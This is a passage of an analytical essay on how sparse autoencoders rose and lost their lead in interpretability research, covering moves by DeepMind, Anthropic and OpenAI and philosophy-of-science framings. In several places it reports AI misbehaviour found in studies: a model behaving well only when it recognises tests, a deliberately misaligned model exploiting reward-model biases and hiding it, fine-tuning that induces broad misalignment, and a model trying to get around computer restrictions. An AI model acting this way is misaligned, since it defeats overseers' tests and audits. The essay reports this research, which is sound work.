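If the neuron studies hold up, the loss will be larger than the one in March 2025. Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs lower priority then because they had done badly in comparisons, which left most of the theory intact. The neuron studies dispute the superposition hypothesis, which had made SAEs seem necessary. In Sharkey's terms, losing that hypothesis would end a wave but not the paradigm, because researchers would still be looking for what networks represent. The essay appeared 19 months after the DeepMind announcement, so it cannot have caused the original retreat.

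The successor would also be older than the framework it replaced, so a search limited to ideas that nobody had yet thought of would have missed it. Tigges and colleagues cite work from 2012 onwards that matched neurons to recognisable concepts. A minority of researchers kept looking for one concept per neuron, although *The Story So Far* treats that search as tried and abandoned. Tigges and colleagues list neuron studies from 2021 to 2026, and inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons could be both sparse and faithful to the model.

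The revived idea differs from the original in its methods. In 2026, AI agents can describe and test more neurons than would have been practical for people a decade earlier, and researchers define a neuron's meaning partly by its effects. It's debatable whether this is a new framework or the return of an old one, but it isn't yet the dominant approach. Shone and Dunlap observed in late November that few interpretability tools used neurons, and that most still used learned features, directions in activation space, or separate models that describe activations in words.

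## What the laboratories announced and what they kept using

Google DeepMind announced that it was giving one kind of SAE research lower priority. Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have made no such announcement, though both put effort into other methods. If most interpretability tools still used learned features in late 2026, the large AI companies can't all have given up on SAEs in 2025.

### Google DeepMind's announcement

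In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In one basic science experiment, the team kept a trained SAE's decoder, discarded the encoder and searched for the best latents on each input, so that it could judge the dictionary independently of the encoder. In another, it compared ways of reviving latents that had stopped activating during training.

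Eleven months later, Smith and colleagues wrote that they were exploring other directions and "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", by which they meant work on understanding and improving SAEs. They said they would keep SAEs in their toolkit, and they still hoped to use them to investigate puzzling behaviour in models. They also said they did not think that SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them.

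They were much more pessimistic about the larger programme. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon and might never do so, and they thought the same of related methods such as transcoders (explained below). They also speculated that the field had put too much work into SAEs. In their view, the main justification for that work had been the hope that SAEs would make everything else in interpretability easier. Once that hope faded, a few good uses no longer justified so much of the field's time.

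They worried more about the shortage of good results elsewhere than about their own experiment on harmful requests, which had not been enough to change their plans. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard for people to find realistic tasks where SAEs beat the baselines.

Smith and colleagues also said they might return to SAE research if they saw an important and tractable direction or significant progress on the core problems. They named Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign and admitted that it is very hard to tell fixable flaws from fundamental ones. In the meantime, they planned to compare models before and after further training, study models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and try to interpret models that reason at length before answering.

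"DeepMind abandoned SAEs" is therefore a poor summary of the announcement. "DeepMind stopped trying to improve SAEs, at least for a while" is closer.

### The pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a larger change. The interpretability team would move away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and instead work on problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) turns out well.

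They would check their progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on today's models and whose results should indicate progress on the problem they really care about. They would start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and try something more complicated only if those failed.

In the post, the team used its own SAE research as a cautionary tale. They had spent much of 2024 on it and now thought they had made "significant tactical errors", mainly by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity. They felt they had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, their reason for starting the work. They repeated that they had lowered the priority of SAEs because the benefits did not justify the field's investment, not because they considered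 SAEs useless.

The DeepMind team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Their best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team said that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier. They also noted that the vector itself might have encouraged bad behaviour, which would be a flaw in the result, but they doubted it.

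Some readers thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important breakthroughs. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories in advance, and would have been worse off considering only plans likely to work within ten years.

The DeepMind team had partly conceded this in the post. They thought undirected research might well produce the biggest insights, and they wanted some of the field to continue with it, though they disagreed about how much of it to do. But they expected researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable. The historical examples do not settle how much undirected research to do, because they leave out the undirected research that led nowhere.

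Yogesh made a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and under the new approach it must compete with simpler methods. The projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

DeepMind would presumably reply that a task can itself test understanding. The post's examples include predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively, and finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model. That seems a good answer for most claims about particular behaviours. It works less well for Elhage and colleagues' hope of making claims about everything a model represents, because success on any number of tasks would not show that researchers had found everything.

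Three weeks after the post, the team released a very large collection of new SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of ten Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For selected layers, the dictionaries have up to about a million latents. The team trained them with a version of the Matryoshka method to reduce absorption. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters.

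When the team announced Gemma Scope 2, it repeated that fundamental research on such tools had lower priority and said it hoped other people would find them useful. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes the release as a response to a "surge of recent work using SAEs". This explanation fits the March announcement, which distinguished using SAEs from improving them. It is good evidence that the team expected demand for SAEs to continue, but weaker evidence that it relied on them for its own projects.

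### Anthropic moves from features to circuits

In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's first announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a far more optimistic essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track, and that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027.

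Amodei's disagreement with DeepMind about SAEs was less direct than it might seem. He credited SAEs with finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. Much of his optimism came from newer work. He wrote that Anthropic had "moved onward" from individual features to circuits. In the essay, he also urged competitors to spend more on interpretability and governments to restrict chip exports to China, partly to give researchers more time, so he had reasons to stress how close the field was to success.

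Anthropic traced the circuits using transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. A transcoder is trained to predict the output y of a layer's neurons from their input x, so it minimises ‖y − ŷ‖², whereas an SAE minimises ‖x − x̂‖². Its latents stand in for the layer's computation, so researchers can trace how a latent in one layer affects latents in later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute directly to the outputs of several layers.

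Researchers then draw an attribution graph for a prompt, in which points are active latents and arrows show how they influence each other. Amodei's example was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" latent activates a "Texas" latent, which combines with one for "capital" to activate "Austin". The same approach showed that a model chose a rhyme before writing the line.

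Transcoders keep the sparse dictionary and the assumption that features are the right units, so they share many of the SAE's problems. Google DeepMind's team found that the two had similar strengths and weaknesses. Even so, the team recommended attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained transcoders. Training the transcoders takes most of the resources the method requires.

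### SAEs in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic also kept using ordinary SAEs. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them "a valuable tool" for describing safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers typically start with a transcript in which a model does something worrying, look for important active latents, and then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. For Claude Opus 4.6's system card (Anthropic's report on a new model), they compared contrasting prompts to find the relevant groups of latents.

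Der and colleagues also explained that this was awkward because an SAE produces a separate set of latents for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands or millions of activations to interpret. Many of these concern syntax or particular words. The researchers therefore tried averaging a model's activations over a whole conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages.

In one test, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out a particular turn from ten, with a success rate of 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary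 latents, because they lost details such as specific phrases.

According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that latents for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model tried to get around restrictions on the computer it was using. Suppressing them made the model behave more aggressively, apparently because it had been using those concepts to recognise what it should avoid. A researcher who knew only the latents' labels would probably have predicted the opposite. In the same audit, Anthropic used a linear probe to detect whether the model knew it was being tested, so SAEs were one of several tools.

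Anthropic was also still supporting research on learned features. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether the feature will be good for steering. DeepMind's team had stepped back from this kind of fundamental question.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's most distinctive new method replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). The verbalizer turns an activation h into a written explanation z, and the reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ of h from z alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

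This objective is almost the same as the reconstruction term in an SAE's loss. It doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early experiments the explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries of text and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished versions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

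Explanations in words can suggest hypotheses that researchers might not have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that somebody had translated into English without translating the answers.

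For a direct comparison with SAEs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about an invented academic paper, which described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Another AI model then acted as auditor, and succeeded if it discovered that the odd behaviours came from Haiku's knowledge of reward-model biases.

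According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new method but no access to the training data won 12–15% of the time. Without the method, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. Their latents revealed individual biases, such as one involving chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

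Two details of the comparison favoured the new method. Both tools trained on generic text that did not include the invented paper, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the paper. The SAE had to learn its latents from scratch. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy of it, so the advantage is legitimate, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of replacing latents with words. The choice of layer also mattered, because natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

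In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the documents about the paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such an SAE is mainly an elaborate search engine for incriminating text. In one condition, auditors could search the initial training data and quickly found the documents there, and the new method had no advantage over search. The method also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours auditors found.

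Natural language autoencoders have problems that SAEs largely avoid. Their explanations often contain false details, and the verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh singles the method out for criticism because nobody can trace an explanation to a particular part of the activation. The method also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes need much less compute at scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some explanations against SAE latents, so for now the two methods are partly complementary.

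### OpenAI uses SAEs and trains sparse networks

OpenAI found a good use for SAEs within months of DeepMind's announcement. Researchers had discovered that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it misbehave much more widely. In June 2025, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* reported that a latent for a misaligned persona controlled this effect. The team found this latent, which represented a toxic character, by using an SAE to compare models before and after fine-tuning. It was active in every model they examined that showed the problem. They could make the misbehaviour worse by steering towards the latent and reduce it by steering away.

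A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activity had fallen most. Turning some of them back up made the misaligned models behave better, though turning many of those down in the original model did little to make it misbehave. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve losing good traits as well as gaining bad ones. On 1 December 2025, the day of DeepMind's pragmatic turn, Dupre la Tour and Mossing were still developing ways to use latents to explain misaligned answers (*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025).

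These studies fit Peng and colleagues' distinction because the OpenAI researchers did not start with a list of personas to detect. The studies are also closer to the uses DeepMind still recommended than to those where other methods had outperformed SAEs.

Meanwhile, other OpenAI researchers were trying to avoid the need for SAEs by training networks that were sparse themselves, rather than looking for a sparse description of a finished network. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. A neuron in an ordinary model may connect to thousands of others, while one in these models connects to only a few dozen.

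In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reported that the small circuits a model used for specific tasks often contained neurons corresponding to natural concepts. In one test, the model had to finish a piece of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The researchers removed everything except a small circuit, which included two neurons and one attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text). The circuit could still do the task, and the full model could not do it without the circuit's connections.

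Gao, who led the project, had also led the GPT-4 SAE work, and OpenAI called the project a complement to the analysis of ordinary networks. OpenAI kept the original view that most neurons in ordinary networks are unreadable. It also kept the aim of complete reverse-engineering, which DeepMind gave up less than three weeks later. The approach has not yet been shown to work on large models. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but less capable, and training is inefficient.

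### How much a change of priority proves

The table summarises what the three companies did. OpenAI's entry is the least certain, because the latest dated SAE study described above is from December 2025.

| Laboratory | SAEs in 2024 | SAEs by late 2026 | What took their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Main research focus, through scaling and basic science | A tool for exploration and a public resource, with no announced return to fundamental research | Projects built around proxy tasks, starting with simple methods such as probes and steering |
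| Anthropic | Main way of finding features in Claude | Still in use for audits and still under development | Attribution graphs for tracing circuits, and natural language autoencoders for some audit work |
| OpenAI | A 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 | In use for studying misalignment at least until December 2025 | Sparse networks, as a complement |

DeepMind's March 2025 announcement seems to be the only explicit one of its kind from a major laboratory, though smaller groups may have made similar decisions with less publicity. Others were still adopting the method. Neuronpedia's 2026 list of releases includes Alibaba's Qwen Scope and David Chanin's SAEs for several recent models. By November 2026, Neuronpedia had also added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, so it was not relying on SAEs alone.

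A critical paper is limited evidence that researchers are leaving a framework, because researchers often criticise a method to improve it. Chanin, for example, led the study of absorption and went on training new SAEs. A change of priority is stronger evidence because it redirects people's working time. The DeepMind team also had an interest in defending SAEs, since it had named them as its main goal and released Gemma Scope. Its members were unlikely to say that the field had over-invested in SAEs unless they believed it.

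A change of priority is weaker evidence than abandonment, because priorities are relative. Suppose a team values another year of SAE research at 10 and its next-best project at 9. If it lowers the first figure to 8, it should move everyone to the other project, even though it values SAE research only a fifth less than before. If the team had stopped using SAEs even where trained ones were freely available, that would suggest it thought they were worth almost nothing. But DeepMind's team recommended SAEs for exploring unfamiliar behaviour and trained a new collection.

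The announcement also adds less to the experimental evidence than it may seem to, because Smith and colleagues at DeepMind based it on poor results on probing, steering and unlearning that readers may already have counted. It does show that experienced SAE researchers judged those results serious enough to change their plans.

The three laboratories' decisions to move effort away from SAEs are not fully independent, so they are weaker evidence than three separate judgments would be. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the comparison across 113 datasets, helped lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders. Dan Mossing worked on both SAEs and sparse networks at OpenAI before joining the same Anthropic project.

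## How researchers classify the episode

Several people in and around the field have written histories of SAEs, and whether the retreat counts as a turnover depends a good deal on which history one accepts. These histories are useful as testimony because they record things that publication counts miss, such as loss of confidence. But each writer chose which methods to include and where to put the dates, and some were promoting an alternative.

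### Sharkey's two waves

Lee Sharkey gave the most detailed history, first in a talk at Google DeepMind and then in June 2025 in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He borrows his scheme from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In this scheme, a new field has no agreed theory or methods until researchers settle on a paradigm. They then do "normal science", using the paradigm to solve puzzles. When enough puzzles they can't solve, or anomalies, accumulate, the field enters a crisis and people start to question its basic assumptions. The crisis ends when researchers gradually agree on something better. Sharkey thinks waves of research within a paradigm go through the same cycle.

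During Sharkey's first wave, many people in deep learning doubted that networks contained any structure worth finding, so documenting some was a contribution in itself. The wave ended with an anomaly, the polysemantic neuron. According to Sharkey, researchers first identified such neurons in deep networks in 2016, and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, drew attention to the problem in 2018. Researchers then made little visible progress on it until *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022.

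The ideas that resolved the crisis already existed. Sharkey traces the superposition hypothesis to a blog post Goh wrote in about 2016, before *Zoom In*, and a similar idea in neuroscience to perhaps 1997. Neuroscientists had also been describing neurons with mixed responses since about 1998. He finds it curious that interpretability researchers took so long to adopt these ideas from neuroscience, since they otherwise shared its outlook.

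By these dates, the second wave began about four years after Olah's warning, and researchers did some of the first wave's best-known work in between, including *Zoom In*. A crisis is therefore not a sign that a replacement is close.

Sharkey thinks DeepMind's March 2025 announcement finally pushed the second wave into its own crisis. Besides the technical failures of SAEs, he lists conceptual gaps, such as the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature or an explanation of why features are arranged geometrically as they are. He also says that some researchers did not feel the need for a new wave, and that people were still making real progress within the old one.

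Some replies dispute the claim that there was a paradigm at all. A commenter, TsviBT, asked what word Sharkey would use instead of "pre-paradigmatic" for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Another suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms". Sharkey doubted that the question had much practical importance, but it does matter for estimating a turnover rate, because if the field never had a working paradigm, the decline of SAEs was one more step in the search for one.

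Other replies, which appear in a fuller copy of *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, question what Sharkey counts as part of the field. A commenter with a neuroscience background pointed out that the ideas he credits to neuroscience mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers worked much more closely together. Another, who found the failure of SAE latents unsurprising, complained that he left out the older literature on explainable machine learning, where researchers had already discussed many of the same weaknesses. A history that covered that literature would include many more methods, and probably none would be dominant for much of the time.

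### Parameter decomposition

Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which his own team developed. An SAE splits up activations, which are the results of a network's computations. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights that do the computing. It rewrites each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of direction v is in the incoming activation and writes that amount along direction u. If the activation is at right angles to v, the piece does nothing, so researchers can delete it for that input without changing the output. W can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. A leftover term makes the pieces sum exactly to W, and training keeps that term small.

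Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the latest version. A second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can be at any strength, including zero. Training tries to keep the model's output roughly the same whatever values r takes, while marking as few pieces as possible as important.

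The team's previous version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), picked the values of r at random. An invented example shows why this can be too lenient. Suppose a decomposition contains 100 useless pairs of pieces, all marked unimportant, and the two pieces in each pair write +1 and −1 along the same direction. At full strength they cancel. At random strengths the errors mostly cancel too, typically leaving a total of about 4 (the square root of 100/6). But keeping every +1 and deleting every −1 gives an error of 100. The new version therefore uses an adversary to search for the most damaging values of r. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversary in training, deleting supposedly unimportant pieces could make the model's predictions worse than random.

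The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for a given accuracy under the standard training objectives. It also showed less feature splitting, and its pieces were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoders. It broke attention layers into understandable parts spread over several attention heads, which SAEs and transcoders have struggled to do. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited one piece by hand to change how the model predicted emoticons.

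The pieces are still not very robust. The adversary could push the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since a strong enough adversary can exploit harmless noise, but they think much more robustness is achievable. They are also unsure how much they need for explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole model.

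The team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. That seems optimistic given the robustness results. The small size of the test model is not a strong objection, because Cunningham and colleagues used SAEs on a model of about the same size in September 2023, and Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet eight months later.

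A commenter on the announcement raised a different worry, that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, whereas a circuit that helps a model deceive people might be in use much more often. The reply was that the method had already found a pair of pieces that the model uses on nearly every token. The method might fail to separate several circuits that are all active nearly all the time.

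The novelty of the approach is also debatable. Adam Shai, replying to Sharkey, replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a passage about parameter decomposition and found that the result described the second wave reasonably well. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggested to Sharkey that parameter decomposition was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself. Sharkey accepted that there were many parallels, and he told Shai that the method kept most of the second wave's ideas.

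Sharkey would change the basic unit from features, which second-wave researchers treat as fundamental, to mechanisms. He defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism. He argues that this would also explain the geometry, because features would lie wherever the network's mechanisms required them to be. He also says that no mechanism can be missing, because the pieces have to add up to the original weights. One commenter doubted that this was much of an advantage, because researchers could explain many small pieces and still be left with one big piece they couldn't explain.

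### The Hendrycks and Hiscott list

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in their May 2025 article for AI Frontiers, give five examples of exciting interpretability work that, in their view, has not "stood the test of time":

- Feature visualisations, from 2015, are images that strongly activate a particular neuron. Many were too strange to interpret, and the neurons often responded to several unrelated things.
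- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model. In 2020, researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they randomised layers of the model.
- In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. It disappeared when they used a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people often find exceptions to the single role that researchers first gave a neuron or circuit.
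- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. Their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format.
- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

This list gives good reasons for caution, but it is a poor record of how often one leading framework replaced another. The BERT result was a warning about a way of reading neurons, and the Chinchilla study was a single application of circuit analysis. Neither was ever the leading framework. Saliency maps and feature visualisations were in use at the same time, so one did not replace the other. Circuit analysis continued after the Chinchilla study, since Anthropic's attribution graphs are a later form of it. Counting the list as five short-lived frameworks would give a very high turnover rate, when the leading framework may have changed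 only once or twice.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the whole enterprise is probably misguided. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare interpretability researchers to meteorologists who insist on following every molecule. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the next wave will fail for the same reason as the last. However, few researchers expect to explain a whole model in a paragraph. Elhage and colleagues hoped for a very long list of features that people or computers could search.

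Their account of DeepMind's announcement differs between two versions of the article. In the AI Frontiers newsletter, they write that Google DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". On the website, they correctly write that researchers there were deprioritising work on SAEs, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability. A reader who saw only the newsletter could reasonably conclude that the laboratory was retreating from the whole field, when the setback was to one tool.

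### Casper, Garriga and Alexander

Most of these histories date from after the retreat, but Casper (2024) wrote *EIS XIII* near the height of the enthusiasm, on the day Anthropic released *Scaling Monosemanticity*. On 5 May 2024, he had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve, with a probability for each. He judged that the paper achieved only the first three, which included demonstrations that SAEs could help with a useful kind of task. The seven it missed included finding and removing a harmful behaviour as effectively as other methods could.

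Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it achieved and −p for each it did not, where p was the probability he had assigned to it, for a total of −0.74. The score equals the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, so he must have expected about 3.74 successes and counted three. This shortfall is smaller than the tone of his post suggests. Every prediction he had put above 50% came true and none of those below 50% did, which suggests he understood the state of SAEs well.

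Casper's main complaint was that Anthropic showed attractive examples without comparing SAEs to baselines. When a commenter asked whether steering counted as a practical task, he answered that a proper test would specify the desired edits in advance and try other methods on them too. Wu and colleagues ran roughly this kind of comparison in 2025, and the SAEs did badly. Casper deserves credit for seeing which evidence was missing, but he did not predict this result or say that SAEs would lose their lead. He wrote that SAE research was not misguided and named several uses it might have.

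In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga describes the same events as a hype cycle. He attributes much of the rise to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers Nanda mentored. On this view, the 2025 collapse was partly a loss of excitement that the results had never justified. SAEs had not helped Garriga's own research on small recurrent networks, but he says he avoided the disappointment because he had missed the peak of the excitement.

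He thinks SAEs might work much better if researchers found a more accurate theory of how models represent concepts. One proposal he mentions treats features as points between a set of extremes instead of as directions. Such a shift would complicate any count of turnovers, because researchers would change their theory but keep using a similar tool.

In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes a collection of techniques, each useful for some things, rather than a successor to SAEs. Linear probes, which he calls the dumbest possible technique, are still widely used, and SAEs are good enough for some everyday work. Models that translate activations into English are close to the state of the art, but their translations can be false and don't explain how the model being studied thinks. He expects such tools to "help around the edges" but doesn't think anyone should rely on them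 as a solution.

If Alexander is right, SAEs lost their lead and nothing else took it. The episode might then not be a turnover, which, as defined earlier, requires another framework to take the lead. But the toolbox approach could itself be treated as a framework, since it has its own standard of using whatever works. DeepMind's pragmatic turn comes close to this.

### Repair and replacement

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to tell a repaired theory from a new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools to solve them, and that a crisis begins when they lose confidence that the paradigm can solve the most worrying puzzles. By this standard, the sparse autoencoder framework would count as replaced if most interpretability researchers took their puzzles from somewhere else.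 Many clearly lost confidence in it in 2025, but by late 2026 they had not agreed on a new source of puzzles. Neurons, weights, circuits and written explanations of activations all had supporters.

Imre Lakatos divided a research programme into a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. For SAEs, the core is probably that activations are sums of a few feature directions and that these features are the network's basic units. The belt includes the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size and the automatic labels. On this reading, TopK SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs and transcoders are repairs. Researchers who use parameter decomposition give up the claim that features are the basic units. Cammarata's neuron research also challenges that claim, since superposition was the reason for looking beyond neurons.

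Lakatos also distinguished healthy programmes, where changes to the belt lead to successful new predictions, from degenerating ones, where they only explain away failures. The record of SAEs is mixed by this standard. Matryoshka training reduced absorption, as Bussmann and colleagues intended, and also improved concept detection. But Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement across more than a year of new designs.

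This test is hard to apply because someone has to decide what belongs in the core. If the core is only the idea that networks compute with sparse, simple parts, then parameter decomposition is a repair too, which is roughly Shai's point. Larry Laudan thought that Lakatos had made cores too rigid, and that scientists often change their deepest assumptions bit by bit. Laudan's view seems closer to the truth for a field this young.

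Laudan also separated accepting a research tradition from pursuing it. He held that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems, but can reasonably work on whichever is making the fastest progress. The distinction fits Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, who stopped pursuing better SAEs without rejecting the superposition hypothesis.

A reasonable rule for classifying the episode combines these ideas. A tool loses its lead when researchers who used to put most of their effort into it move that effort elsewhere. A wave loses its lead only when researchers stop assuming its core claims in new work and most of them assume something else. A paradigm has changed when researchers in the field ask different kinds of questions and judge answers by different standards.

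### Hindsight and personal stakes

Histories written after a disappointment tend to make it look inevitable. Sharkey, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote within three months of DeepMind's announcement, and they and Garriga all treat it as important evidence, so their agreement is partly based on a single event. It is also easier to divide history into neatly dated periods in hindsight. In 2019, it would have been hard to tell whether polysemantic neurons marked the end of a wave or were just a nuisance.

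Later events can also change how researchers divide the history into periods. In Sharkey's history, the first wave failed because researchers had not taken superposition seriously. If Cammarata is right, researchers were better off reading neurons, and the second wave was a detour. The two men both work at Goodfire, yet they give nearly opposite accounts of which wave went wrong.

Sharkey has an obvious interest in describing the second wave as in crisis, since he is offering a way out. But he is also best known for early research on SAEs, and admitting their faults must have been somewhat uncomfortable. Hendrycks has less to lose. The article recommends representation engineering, a method he has worked on himself, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. This method shares more with the approach he criticises than the article suggests. One reader replied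 that it also assumes that models represent concepts as directions. Another reported finding useful patterns in groups of SAE latents that were active together, which doesn't clearly support either side.

Casper had been asking for practical comparisons before SAEs failed them, so the results supported his general view of the field. Garriga and Alexander have the least at stake, since neither is promoting a successor of his own. Alexander is also the furthest from the research, and he describes his article as a reference for his own use. The writers' positions are a reason to trust them more on what happened than on how large a change it was, though they don't make any of the accounts wrong.

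### Coding the episode

The table applies the rule to each size of framework. The wave has two rows because the answer depends on whether a crisis is enough to end a wave.

| Framework | Start | End | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: SAEs | September 2023, with the first results on language models | March 2025, with DeepMind's announcement | 18 months |
| Wave: SAEs and close relatives, with superposition and features as basic units, if a crisis ends it | September 2022, with *Toy Models of Superposition* | March 2025 | 2.5 years |
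| The same wave, if only a replacement ends it | September 2022 | Still contested in late November 2026 | At least 4.2 years |
| Paradigm: finding what networks represent | Before 2012 | None | No change |

The 18-month lifespan given for the tool depends heavily on one laboratory. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in 2026, and sparse coding had more papers in 2025 than any other category of interpretability research. Someone who wanted evidence from the whole field could therefore also leave that row without an end date. If it must have one, March 2025 is still the most defensible, because a leading team publicly moved its effort elsewhere that month.

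For the wave, the longer figure follows the rule more closely. Sharkey dates a crisis to 2025, not a replacement, and the crisis of his first wave lasted about four years. The 2.5-year figure measures how long confidence took to break, but people who say that a framework lasts only a few years usually mean the time until it is replaced.

The last row could be wrong in one respect. Sharkey's definition of a paradigm includes a field's standards for a worthwhile contribution, and DeepMind's team changed its standards in December 2025, when it began to ask for progress on proxy tasks instead of better descriptions of networks. If most of the field did the same, the paradigm would change even if everyone kept using probes and SAEs. But in late 2026 researchers at Goodfire were still trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as were some at OpenAI when they last described their work on sparse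 circuits.

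## Estimating a turnover rate from the episode

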